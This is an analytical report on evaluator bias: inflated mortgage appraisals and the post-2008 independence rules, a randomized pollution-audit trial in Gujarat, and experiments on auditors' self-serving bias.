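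Requests for reconsideration can raise values through honest corrections. An appraiser may have missed a good comparable sale, and a lender that points this out improves the appraisal. But lenders have little reason to point out a mistake that made the value too high. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, and half of its appraisals come in at $290,000 and half at $310,000. If the lender gets half of the low ones corrected to $300,000 and leaves the high ones alone, the average rises to $302,500, so the appraisals are now biased upward even though each correction was accurate.

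One appraiser, named Tipton, encountered several of these channels in a single case. The Center for Public Integrity describes a buyer in a new development whose lender belonged to the developer. The paperwork Tipton received from eAppraiseIT included an estimated value of $245,000, but Tipton valued the house at $237,000. The lender then sent other comparable sales through eAppraiseIT and asked for a reconsideration. Tipton refused to change the report, and says the work then stopped. The lender's motive is still uncertain, since its comparable sales might have been better than Tipton's.

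None of this evidence can show which forms of pressure raised values the most. Losing a client, for instance, could mean losing a broker who sent two jobs a year or a lender who supplied half of an appraiser's income.

### An intermediary with the same client

An appraisal management company is supposed to keep loan staff away from appraisers. eAppraiseIT was in a poor position to do this because Washington Mutual was its largest client and, according to the complaint, provided nearly 30% of its New York business. While an appraiser who refused to raise a value risked losing some assignments, eAppraiseIT risked losing an account that brought it more than 260,000 appraisals nationwide.

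Washington Mutual could also send work to another appraisal management company. An expert for the California borrowers described a "champion-challenger" system in which the company with fewer requests for reconsideration got more work. The expert reported that Washington Mutual cut eAppraiseIT's share in some regions in September 2006 because its values were not high enough. A low number of requests does not necessarily indicate good quality, because when lenders mainly dispute low values, a company can reduce the number by hiring better appraisers or, more easily, more accommodating ones.

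The company also did not fully separate appraisers from information about the loan. The same expert reported that Washington Mutual gave them loan amounts, as well as values for refinances, which could reveal the figure the lender needed.

According to AppraisersBlogs' *New York Attorney General v. eAppraiseIT*, the case led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, the independence rules that took effect in 2009. The case does not show that management companies usually pass pressure on. In October Research's survey, 25% of appraisers named these companies as a source of pressure, but that doesn't settle the question either, because many of the others may never have worked for one. Still, eAppraiseIT's emails suggest that an effective intermediary would have to be able to deliver low values without losing business to a competitor that delivers higher ones.

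## Whether the independence rules after 2008 reduced the bias

The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which grew out of the New York case against eAppraiseIT, took effect on May 1, 2009. It was meant to stop lenders from rewarding appraisers who supplied the values they wanted. The most direct estimate is that the code made low appraisals about 2 percentage points more common. It had little visible effect on the share of appraisals that exactly matched the contract price. By 2015, low appraisals had become less common again.

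### What the code changed

Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, their regulator and New York's attorney general agreed on a first version of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct in March 2008. It would have required lenders to give up their appraisal management subsidiaries, according to American Banker's *Seldom Heard Appraisals of Home Valuation Code*. The revised version, which FHFA (2008) announced that December, let lenders keep these subsidiaries under certain conditions.

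The code was a private agreement rather than a federal regulation, and major federal bank regulators opposed it. Lenders still had little choice but to follow it, because a lender that broke it could lose the right to sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies accounted for about 69% of new mortgages in 2009, according to *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015).

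FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2008) contains these main rules:

- Only the lender, or a firm it authorizes, may select and pay the appraiser. Mortgage brokers and real estate agents may not.
- Loan production staff, and anyone who earns a commission when a loan closes, may not choose appraisers or discuss anything with them that could affect the value. A small lender that can't fully separate these jobs must show that it has other safeguards.
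- Lenders may not withhold payment or future work to influence a value, or ask for an estimate before the appraisal is complete.
- A lender that drops an appraiser from its approved list must promptly send written notice, with evidence of a substantive reason such as poor work.
- A lender may order a second appraisal only if it has reason to think the first was flawed, or under a policy it set in advance. It must then use the most reliable appraisal rather than the highest.

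The code also required lenders to recheck a random 10% of their appraisals, or another statistically significant share. Unlike a ban on pressure, a recheck tests the appraised values themselves. But each lender checked appraisals it had ordered itself, and it had to report findings only if they were adverse.

The code barred lenders from telling appraisers what value they hoped for or how much the borrower wanted to borrow, but it still let them share the sale contract, which shows the price. The ban could therefore keep the lender's target value from appraisers in refinances but not in purchases. Lenders also still had to use the lower of the contract price and the appraised value, so a low appraisal could still endanger a loan. The code did not remove the cause of price matching if appraisers do it because of anchoring or to keep the lender from losing a sale.

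### From private code to federal law

Other rules soon overlapped with the code. A Federal Reserve rule on appraiser independence took effect on October 1, 2009. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The act ended the code but wrote most of the Federal Reserve's protections into the Truth in Lending Act, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Federal Reserve Board's Interim Final Rule on Valuation Independence*. The act also extended the independence rules to loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not buy, and required lenders to pay independent appraisers customary fees.

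Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac replaced the code with their own requirements in October 2010. The current version, Fannie Mae's *Appraiser Independence Requirements*, keeps the separation between loan production and appraisal. It also forbids loan officers to pick an appraiser from a list, and lenders may not send an appraiser comparable sales before assigning the job.

The independence requirements still make an exception for the sales contract, which a lender may give to the appraiser, and Fannie Mae's Selling Guide requires the lender to do so. Real estate agents may also still talk to the appraiser. Fannie Mae (2023) calls them a valuable source of information and prohibits only attempts to influence the appraisal. Providing information can be hard to distinguish from trying to influence the appraisal, for example when an agent gives the appraiser three expensive comparable sales.

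### Separating the code from the housing crash

The share of appraisals that were low rose from 9.1% before the code to 15.0% in the six months after it took effect. Over the same period, the share at least 5% above the contract price fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, while the share at the contract price or up to 1% above it rose slightly.

These figures from Ding and Nakamura come from the housing crisis, when foreclosed homes were selling cheaply and appraisers could use them as comparable sales. That would have produced more low appraisals even without the code. The share of low appraisals had already risen from between 4% and 6% in 2006 and 2007 to 8.3% in the last quarter of 2008.

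In *Strengthening Appraiser Independence and Improving the Valuation Process* (2009), FHFA denied that the code led to lower appraisals. It attributed them to the market alone, pointing out that house prices had begun to fall long before the code.

Ding and Nakamura tried to separate the two causes with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change over the same period in a group it doesn't cover. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any extra change in the covered group is the effect of the rule.

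The code applied to loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which may not buy loans above a certain limit, then $417,000 in most areas. The data contained rounded contract prices but no loan amounts, so Ding and Nakamura assumed a down payment of 20% and set a price cutoff at 1.25 times the limit, or about $521,000. They compared homes priced above the cutoff with homes priced between half the cutoff and the cutoff. They left out April and May 2009, when lenders were adjusting to the code.

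| Appraised value | Covered group, before | Covered group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the price | 10.99% | 15.19% | 11.43% | 14.16% | +1.47 points |
| Exact match | 34.69% | 36.13% | 38.04% | 39.94% | −0.46 points |
| Up to 5% above | 40.69% | 39.38% | 34.88% | 33.99% | −0.42 points |
| More than 5% above | 13.63% | 9.31% | 15.65% | 11.91% | −0.58 points |

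The share of low appraisals rose by 4.20 percentage points in the covered group and 2.73 points in the comparison group, a difference of 1.47 points. The difference grew to 2.1 points when Ding and Nakamura adjusted for the lender, the metropolitan area, recent price changes, foreclosures and other local conditions. If these estimates are right, the code caused between a third and a half of the rise in the covered group.

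The share of very high values fell almost as much in the comparison group as in the covered group. After the adjustments, the difference was only 1.2 points and weakly significant. Ding and Nakamura treat such values as inflated, but an appraisal 5% above the price does no more to help the sale than one that matches it. The fall from 22.3% to 14.6% was therefore probably due more to lower prices in comparable sales than to reduced pressure on appraisers.

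### How far to trust the comparison

The estimated effect on low appraisals was 3.0 points over the first three months and 1.9 points over a year. Ding and Nakamura suggest that lenders and regulators gradually adjusted to the new system. The Federal Reserve's rule may also have narrowed the gap, because it applied similar restrictions to larger loans from October 2009.

A more serious problem is that the code also covered most of the comparison group. Only about 23% of mortgage buyers above the price line took out a loan too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The others made a bigger down payment and stayed within the limit. If the code had affected all covered loans equally, the 2.1-point difference would come entirely from that 23%, and the full effect would be about 9 points. But the share of low appraisals in the covered group rose by only about 4 points in total, so an effect that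 large would mean that low appraisals would have become less common during a housing crash without the code.

Ding and Nakamura have a reasonable answer. Buyers who stayed within the limit by making a bigger down payment could get a somewhat low appraisal and still keep their loan-to-value ratio below 80%. Appraisers had less reason to inflate values for them, so the code had less bias to remove. If so, 2.1 points is a minimum estimate of the code's effect. But the estimate then depends on comparing cheaper homes with more expensive ones, and the two groups may have fared differently in the crash for reasons unrelated to the code.

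The results by state raise a similar doubt. In Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where the crash was worst, the estimated effect was 4.7 points. Elsewhere it was 0.9 points and weakly significant. Appraisers in the four states may have had more overpriced contracts to resist, or the comparison may not have fully removed the effect of the crash.

### The cost to borrowers

Ding and Nakamura applied the same method to mortgage applications, this time with exact loan amounts. The share of applications that lenders denied for insufficient collateral fell after the code took effect, but it fell less among covered loans. After adjustments, the difference was 1.2 percentage points. Over a full year, it was 0.5 points.

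Denials of covered loans for any reason were 3.3 points higher than they would have been if they had followed the trend for larger loans, which is more than the 2.1-point rise in low appraisals. Unless the code affected appraisals more than Ding and Nakamura estimated, some of the extra denials must have had another cause. Lenders may have been changing their standards for larger and smaller loans at different speeds, which could also account for part of the 1.2 points.

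Whether the extra denials did harm depends on the accuracy of the low appraisals. A low appraisal could save a buyer from overpaying just before prices fell further, but if it was mistaken, it could end a sound purchase. Counting low appraisals does not distinguish these cases, so the study shows that appraisers' behavior changed but not that their values became more accurate.

Many lenders turned to appraisal management companies, which raised concerns about mistakes because these companies often paid appraisers less and might send someone who did not know the area. Ding and Nakamura warn that the code made it harder to get a mortgage during the crash and may have deepened the fall in prices. FHFA conceded that the code might initially have slowed appraisals, but attributed higher closing costs to tighter lending standards and investors' fear of fraud.

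### Exact matches did not fall

Exact matches became slightly more common in both of Ding and Nakamura's groups. The rise was about half a point smaller in the covered group, so the code may have limited the increase a little. Calem and colleagues' yearly figures, which come from the same data source, don't show a fall either.

| Year | Low appraisals | Exact matches | Up to 5% above | More than 5% above |
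|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.5% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| 2008 | 6.1% | 31.1% | 41.1% | 21.6% |
| 2009 | 12.1% | 33.2% | 38.6% | 16.1% |
| 2010 | 10.1% | 34.6% | 40.4% | 14.9% |
| 2011 | 8.8% | 37.0% | 39.4% | 14.8% |
| Early 2012 | 10.1% | 36.4% | 39.7% | 13.8% |

The 25% to 30% range in the 2018 version of the study is consistent with a modest fall but not a large one.

Exact matches could have held steady even if appraisers had become more honest. When the market falls, some estimates that would have been above the contract price drop to about that level, and appraisers may report the contract price itself. These new matches can offset those lost to low appraisals. However, the figures contain no evidence that appraisers stopped using the contract price as a target.

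Later accounts have made the code look much more effective. In their 2016 paper, Eriksen and colleagues write that Calem and colleagues found appraisals under the code to be 80% less likely to match the contract price. The original finding was that, in 2009, appraisals ordered through management companies were about 80% *as likely* to match as those ordered directly by lenders. This figure refers to odds, and it leaves out appraisals more than 1% above the price. About four in five of the remaining appraisals matched the price or came in just above it, so the difference between the two groups was only about 4 percentage points.

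Calem and colleagues found less "information loss" under the code, but in that part of the study they calculated it as 50% minus the share of low appraisals. An increase in low appraisals therefore counts as an improvement even if exact matches also increase.

### Conflicting results for refinances

The code should have had a better chance of reducing bias in refinance appraisals, because these have no contract price and the code barred lenders from supplying a target value of their own. Two studies found that it did.

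Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, compared refinance loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with other refinance loans. For each house, they took the price from an earlier purchase, adjusted it for local price changes, and subtracted it from the 2009 appraisal. This measure of bias fell more among the loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the code covered.

*Can regulation de-bias appraisers?* (2020) reports that the code reduced inflated refinance valuations at large lenders by 16%, compared with small lenders and a placebo sample. At that rate, about 84 of every 100 inflated valuations would have remained. Small lenders are a useful comparison because the code gave them more leeway, though it did not exempt them entirely.

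The studies disagree about how the code affected defaults. Shi and Zhang found that covered loans made after May 2009 defaulted less often than the other refinance loans, but better appraisals may not be the reason. Lenders were tightening their standards in 2009 for many reasons, and if they did so more for loans they planned to sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, those loans would have defaulted less anyway. *Can regulation de-bias appraisers?* found that the code led to significantly more defaults. Lower valuations could have caused this by raising borrowers' interest rates, and the study did find that the code affected rates.

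The studies also differ on where the code seemed to work best. In the 2020 study, the effect was strongest in markets with few sales and little distress, while Ding and Nakamura found the largest effect on purchases in the most distressed states. This may be because refinances and purchases respond differently, but it is still hard to say where similar rules would help most.

### A partial rebound

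Among purchase loans that Fannie Mae bought, the share of appraisals at or above the contract price fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015, according to the 2016 paper by Eriksen and colleagues. The share averaged about 97% from 1992 to 2015, so it was about one percentage point above average in 2007 and one point below in 2015.

Because these were completed loans, they leave out many low appraisals. Data on applications show a similar pattern, but with higher rates of low appraisals. These made up 4.5% of the total in 2007, 12.1% in 2009 and 7.9% from 2013 to 2017, although the last figure comes from a different set of records.

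Calem and colleagues found that the early gains were shrinking by 2012. In one version of their analysis, information loss dropped by about 3.5 points when the code took effect, but it rose by 0.23 points per quarter over the whole period. At that pace, the rise would cancel the drop in about four years.

The recovery in house prices may explain much of the rebound, since rising prices make it easier to find comparable sales that support a contract. But some of the old incentives survived the rules. From 2012 to 2015, appraisers in Agarwal and colleagues' data lost work after low appraisals, although lenders could no longer legally withhold work to influence a value. Appraisers also still favored familiar loan officers, even though those officers could no longer choose them.

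### What management companies added

The code did not require lenders to use an appraisal management company, but many saw it as the easiest way to show they complied. In Ding and Nakamura's data, the share of appraisals ordered through these companies rose from about 4.5% in the second quarter of 2009 to 47.6% at the end of 2011. It was 64.6% in the 2013–2017 records of Eriksen and colleagues.

Ding and Nakamura found that low appraisals were 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points less common when lenders ordered appraisals directly than when they used a management company. That difference could arise because management companies use different appraisers than lenders do. Eriksen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each appraiser's work for management companies with the same appraiser's other work. They could do this because 92.4% of appraisers had done at least one job through a management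 company and only 22.3% worked exclusively for them.

The same appraiser was 3.3 percentage points less likely to weight the comparable sales enough to reach the contract price when a management company was involved. This effect is larger than that of working with a familiar lender, loan officer or broker. However, when the plain average of the comparable sales was below the contract price, appraisers working through management companies still used unequal weights to go above that average in 68.7% of cases.

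Knowing the contract price seems to affect appraisals far more than using a management company does. Two appraisers valued each foreclosed home in one comparison, but only one knew the contract price. The gap in how often their values confirmed that price was about fifteen times the effect of a management company, although the appraisers' different clients may explain part of the gap. A management company can keep a loan officer from calling the appraiser, but it normally gives the appraiser the contract.

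The advantage of management companies may also have shrunk as they grew. In the data of Calem and colleagues, the companies' appraisals had 44% lower odds of matching the contract price than other appraisals in 2007, but only 15% lower in 2011. Before the code, the lenders that used management companies may have been the ones that most wanted independent values. Afterward, lenders that only wanted to satisfy the rules began using them too, and may have put more pressure on the companies.

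### Assigning appraisers by rotation

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which guarantees mortgages for veterans, limits the lender's influence more directly. It assigns appraisers from its own panel in rotation, so a lender can't respond to a low value by sending the next job to someone more accommodating. If fear of losing work is a major cause of exact matches, they should be less common in VA appraisals.

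There seems to be no direct test of this. The closest evidence comes from Calem and colleagues, who looked at ZIP codes where more than a quarter of mortgage applications were for loans backed by the VA or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Among appraisals no more than 1% above the contract price, the odds of a match were 9% to 23% lower in these ZIP codes, depending on the year, than in ZIP codes where the share was 10% to 25%. Calem and colleagues suggest that VA and FHA appraisals may be better or receive closer scrutiny.

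This is weak support for rotation. The study did not identify which appraisals were for VA loans, and it combined two agencies with different rules. Neighborhoods with many VA loans also differ from others in ways that the controls may have missed. A better test would compare each appraiser's VA appraisals with their other work, as Eriksen and colleagues did for management companies.

Rotation may also cause delays if the next appraiser in line is busy. VA appraisals take about seven business days on average (Furlan Nunes, 2026, *VA updates appraisal rules, adjusts fees in some regions*), but this average does not show how much time rotation adds. In June 2026, the VA revised its property requirements and some regional fees to speed up appraisals.

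### The rules in December 2026

Some purchases now go ahead without an appraisal, under waivers that Fannie Mae calls value acceptance. A waiver removes the risk that an appraiser will yield to pressure, along with the only human opinion that could fall below the contract price. Without an appraised value, the lender calculates the loan-to-value ratio from the price alone. Protection against inflated prices then depends on how well the software screens contract prices.

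Waivers will also make bias harder to measure. Suppose 8% of all appraisals would be low, and the software waives appraisals for half of all purchases, choosing only homes where the appraisal would not have been low. The share of low appraisals among the rest would double to 16% without any appraiser becoming more independent.

Lenders have a new reason to seek appraisal waivers. A redesigned report format became mandatory on November 2, 2026. Two months earlier, McNamara (2026) reported in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* that the change could shrink an aging pool of appraisers. The lenders AnnieMac and Lower were relying on waivers and in-house teams to avoid delays and a jump in fees like that of 2022. It is too early to know whether the format has changed the values appraisers report.

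People with a stake in the sale can still ask an appraiser to reconsider a value. Fannie Mae bars loan officers and real estate agents from substantive discussions of value with the appraiser, but lets them ask for an explanation or point out a factual error to be corrected. Eriksen and colleagues note that the Dodd-Frank Act also lets them ask the appraiser to consider additional comparable sales. The independence rules do not require lenders to question high values as often as low ones, so even honest corrections can raise the average appraised value.

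### Proposals still without a trial

Eriksen and colleagues argue in their two papers that the existing reforms are not enough, and they suggest several others. Nobody appears to have tested any of these proposals in ordinary mortgage lending.

- Lenders could withhold the contract price from appraisers.
- Appraisers could have to document and justify the weight they give each comparable sale, instead of only explaining which sales received the most weight.
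- Appraisers could report a range of values instead of a single figure. This would be more honest about their uncertainty. But an appraiser who wanted to please a lender could make the range wide enough to include the contract price.
- Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could define condition, quality and view more precisely, with pictures. This should reduce accidental disagreements between appraisers and make deliberate misreporting easier to spot.
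- Regulators could set consistent standards for the role of management companies, although the 3.3-point effect suggests that this alone would leave most of the bias in place.

Calem and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators and the companies that package mortgages for investors experiment with how lenders value homes. For example, a lender could withhold the contract from appraisers on a random half of its orders and have a second appraiser check a sample of the appraisals from each half. Random assignment would make the two groups of homes alike on average, so researchers would not need expensive houses as a stand-in for houses the rule did not cover.

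## Experiments with auditors

Four economists ran a randomized trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. False reports that pollution was within the legal limit fell by about 80%, and the audited plants then polluted less. Other researchers have found in laboratory experiments that people who work for one side often can't give an unbiased opinion, even when they try to and are paid for accuracy.

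### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. For the client, any reading below the legal limit was good enough.

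Under the scheme, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But when Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, interviewed the regulator, the auditors and the plants, all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator used the reports so little that industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the requirement abolished.

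The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 randomly chosen plants had to use a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
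- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the back-checks but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings agreed with the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

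The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these plants without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what an independent team found at the same plants.

### How the cluster under the limit changed

The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, much as appraisals cluster at the contract price. The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, which has a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

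| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates just under the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants just under the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants at or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 81%, but the auditors' particulate readings still clustered under the limit more than the back-checks did.

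The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it less work to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Auditors may therefore have reported some false readings to save effort rather than to protect a dirty plant.

If the audit readings clustered under the limit because plants cleaned up just enough to comply, or because the authorities set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet, the back-checks should have clustered there too. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their equipment more carefully that day, so an honest audit reading could be lower than a later back-check. But this doesn't explain why the gap shrank so much under the new system, where plants also knew the dates and had more reason to prepare.

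Better auditors do not explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that, over the two years, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system than under the old one. A stricter comparison, which subtracted the back-check from each reading, found an effect in the same direction, but it used far less data and the result was not statistically significant.

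### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system had average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, puts the overall reduction at 28%.

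The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. But Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had poor records and high levels of other pollutants.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution much. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator ordered a power cut or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

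Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and that the resulting drop in pollution is worth $7,300 per plant. They warn that these estimates rest on strong assumptions and that their accounting of the costs of reducing pollution is incomplete.

### Which parts mattered

The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would not work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work, even with occasional back-checks. Higher pay without back-checks would let an auditor take the extra money and keep inventing readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

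Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the start, a year before the accuracy pay began, so the other parts of the system must have had some effect without it. When the pay began, their readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old system, which suggests that paying for accuracy also helped.

However, other things changed at the same time. The researchers showed auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings and reassigned auditors to plants. The number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27. There were also no back-checks of old-system plants until the end of the second year, so the jump shows that reported pollution rose, but it is not direct evidence that the reports became more accurate.

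Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks had an effect of their own. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants still under the old system, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen there too. Random assignment and pooled pay began together, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

### From the trial to a permanent system

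Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software that leaves neither officials nor auditors any choice. According to J-PAL's case study, plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. The study's description of the permanent scheme does not mention back-checks or pay tied to accuracy.

India's national auditor later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Its 2022 review, CAG's *Other important issues*, found that air pollution readings in the reports did not match those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. The review does not give the size or direction of the differences, so they could reflect honest readings on different days. The plants included refineries and power stations, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the trial. Random assignment may produce better reports, but the regulator still has to read them, and it had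 not followed up on missing data. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, so it is unclear whether companies can still choose their own auditors in some cases.

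Gujarat was an unusual place for a trial. Greenstone (2013) describes an overstretched regulator that did not trust the audits enough to base strong sanctions on them. 3ie, a funder, attributes part of the study's impact to Gujarat's history of court supervision and citizen activism, and to broad agreement that the old system was failing. An industry satisfied with its auditors might resist a similar reform.

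Pollution is also easier to check than many other things auditors evaluate. A second team can sample the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later. No instrument measures the value of a house or the chance that a company's customers won't pay their debts, so a back-check of either is another opinion. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets if the reforms are adapted to them. Duflo and colleagues are more cautious. They note that assignments longer than a year may work better for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books. They also note that even in Gujarat, the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

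### Practicing auditors and the question of who hired them

Unlike an auditor who invents a pollution reading, an accountant deciding how much a company's brand is worth may sincerely believe a figure that suits the client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

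Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for such bias in 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one case, a sporting goods retailer had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all $1.28 million in fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

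Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The cases were otherwise identical, and the clients were hypothetical. The auditors' estimates of the correct figures also favored the company when they were working for it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the auditors gave their own figure before judging the company's and others gave it afterward, but the order made no detectable difference. This is a reason not to rely on blinding alone, since an evaluator who hasn't yet considered the client's number may still know which side the client is on. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

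Approval was low partly because the cases were deliberately aggressive. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Real clients might have more influence than these invented ones, but auditors also face lawsuits over real audits.

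### Paying for an unbiased answer

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues tested whether people could set their bias aside when they stood to gain from it. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent advising each of them. All four read the same information about a company. The buyer and seller each gave a public valuation, which their own agent endorsed or suggested changing.

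The agents then valued the company again in a private report that only the experimenter would see. They were instructed to be as impartial as possible and would earn $3 if their figure was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel's value was $14 million. Afterward, the agents estimated how much their role had changed their private valuation.

| Experiment | Buyers' agents, private value | Sellers' agents, private value | Gap | Gap the agents attributed to their roles |
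|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of pay | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Different personal relationships | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million | $1.8 million |

The agents knew that their roles had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. They were also too confident in their accuracy. In the second of these experiments, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

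How clients paid their agents made no significant difference to the private valuations. Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. Even those on a flat fee favored their own side. Agents who never met their client seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference was smaller than expected and could have been chance.

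Anchoring explains only part of this, because the agents' roles still mattered after Moore and colleagues accounted for the valuation each client had given. Agents may also have repeated their public position in private to appear consistent. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel even more pressure to appear consistent.

These experiments do not show that accuracy pay is useless. Every agent could earn it, so there was no group without it for comparison, and $3 is a small reward. The participants were mostly young adults recruited through newspaper advertisements and flyers on two university campuses. They made one valuation and got no feedback on it, whereas the Gujarat auditors could earn their bonus by measuring properly. Accuracy pay may work better when evaluators know how to become more accurate.

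There is also evidence that pressure from colleagues can counteract the bias. Three researchers, including Bazerman, argued in 1997 that auditors working for clients found it "psychologically impossible" to stay objective. King (2002), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, found that the bias disappeared when the participants playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to conform to group goals. This is a good reason to doubt that objectivity is impossible. But colleagues can also reinforce the bias if their main goal is to keep the client.

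### Penalties, disclosure and sincere bias

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased the penalties for accounting fraud. Moore and colleagues argue that this does little about a bias auditors can't see in themselves. Punishment is also unlikely and may come years later, while auditors have to deal with an unhappy client right away. Severe penalties on paper were not enough to prevent even deliberate false reports in Gujarat, where auditors had little reason to expect anyone to check.

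When auditors disclose a conflict of interest, their bias remains and investors have to allow for it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article, summarized by Martin, that investors cannot do this accurately and that disclosure may even make auditors more biased. They also doubted that stricter accounting standards would help much, because a little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgments. Cain, who wrote a dissertation on disclosure at Carnegie Mellon University, also found that disclosure has many shortcomings.

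The agents in the laboratory could not have disclosed their bias accurately. An investor who corrected the agents' valuations by the amounts they reported would have removed only about an eighth of the gap in one experiment and a third in the other. A back-check works whether evaluators are lying or sincere, because it does not depend on them understanding their own bias.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the only way to eliminate the conflict of interest may be to end the evaluator's allegiance to one side. Their agents still worked for a buyer or a seller, even when paid a flat fee. In Gujarat, auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, and the plant had no say in who audited it.

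## What company audit records show

In the United States, accounting offices that publicly criticized a client's financial controls later grew more slowly. Some companies also replaced their auditor when a new one was more likely to give a favorable opinion. The evidence on remedies is harder to interpret than the results of the pollution trial in Gujarat, because no comparable trial seems to have randomly assigned auditors to listed companies.

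### Who hires the auditor

Every US company listed on a stock exchange must have an independent accounting firm audit its yearly financial statements. The audit committee, a group of the company's directors, chooses the firm, and the company pays it. About 5% of companies change auditors in a given year, according to CSU College of Business' *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. A firm that wins a client therefore usually collects fees from it for many years.

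The client's number in an audit is the profit that the company's managers want to report. It can't be hidden from the auditor, because the audit consists of checking it. An auditor who thinks the profit is too high normally asks the managers to correct it, and can issue an unfavorable opinion if they refuse.

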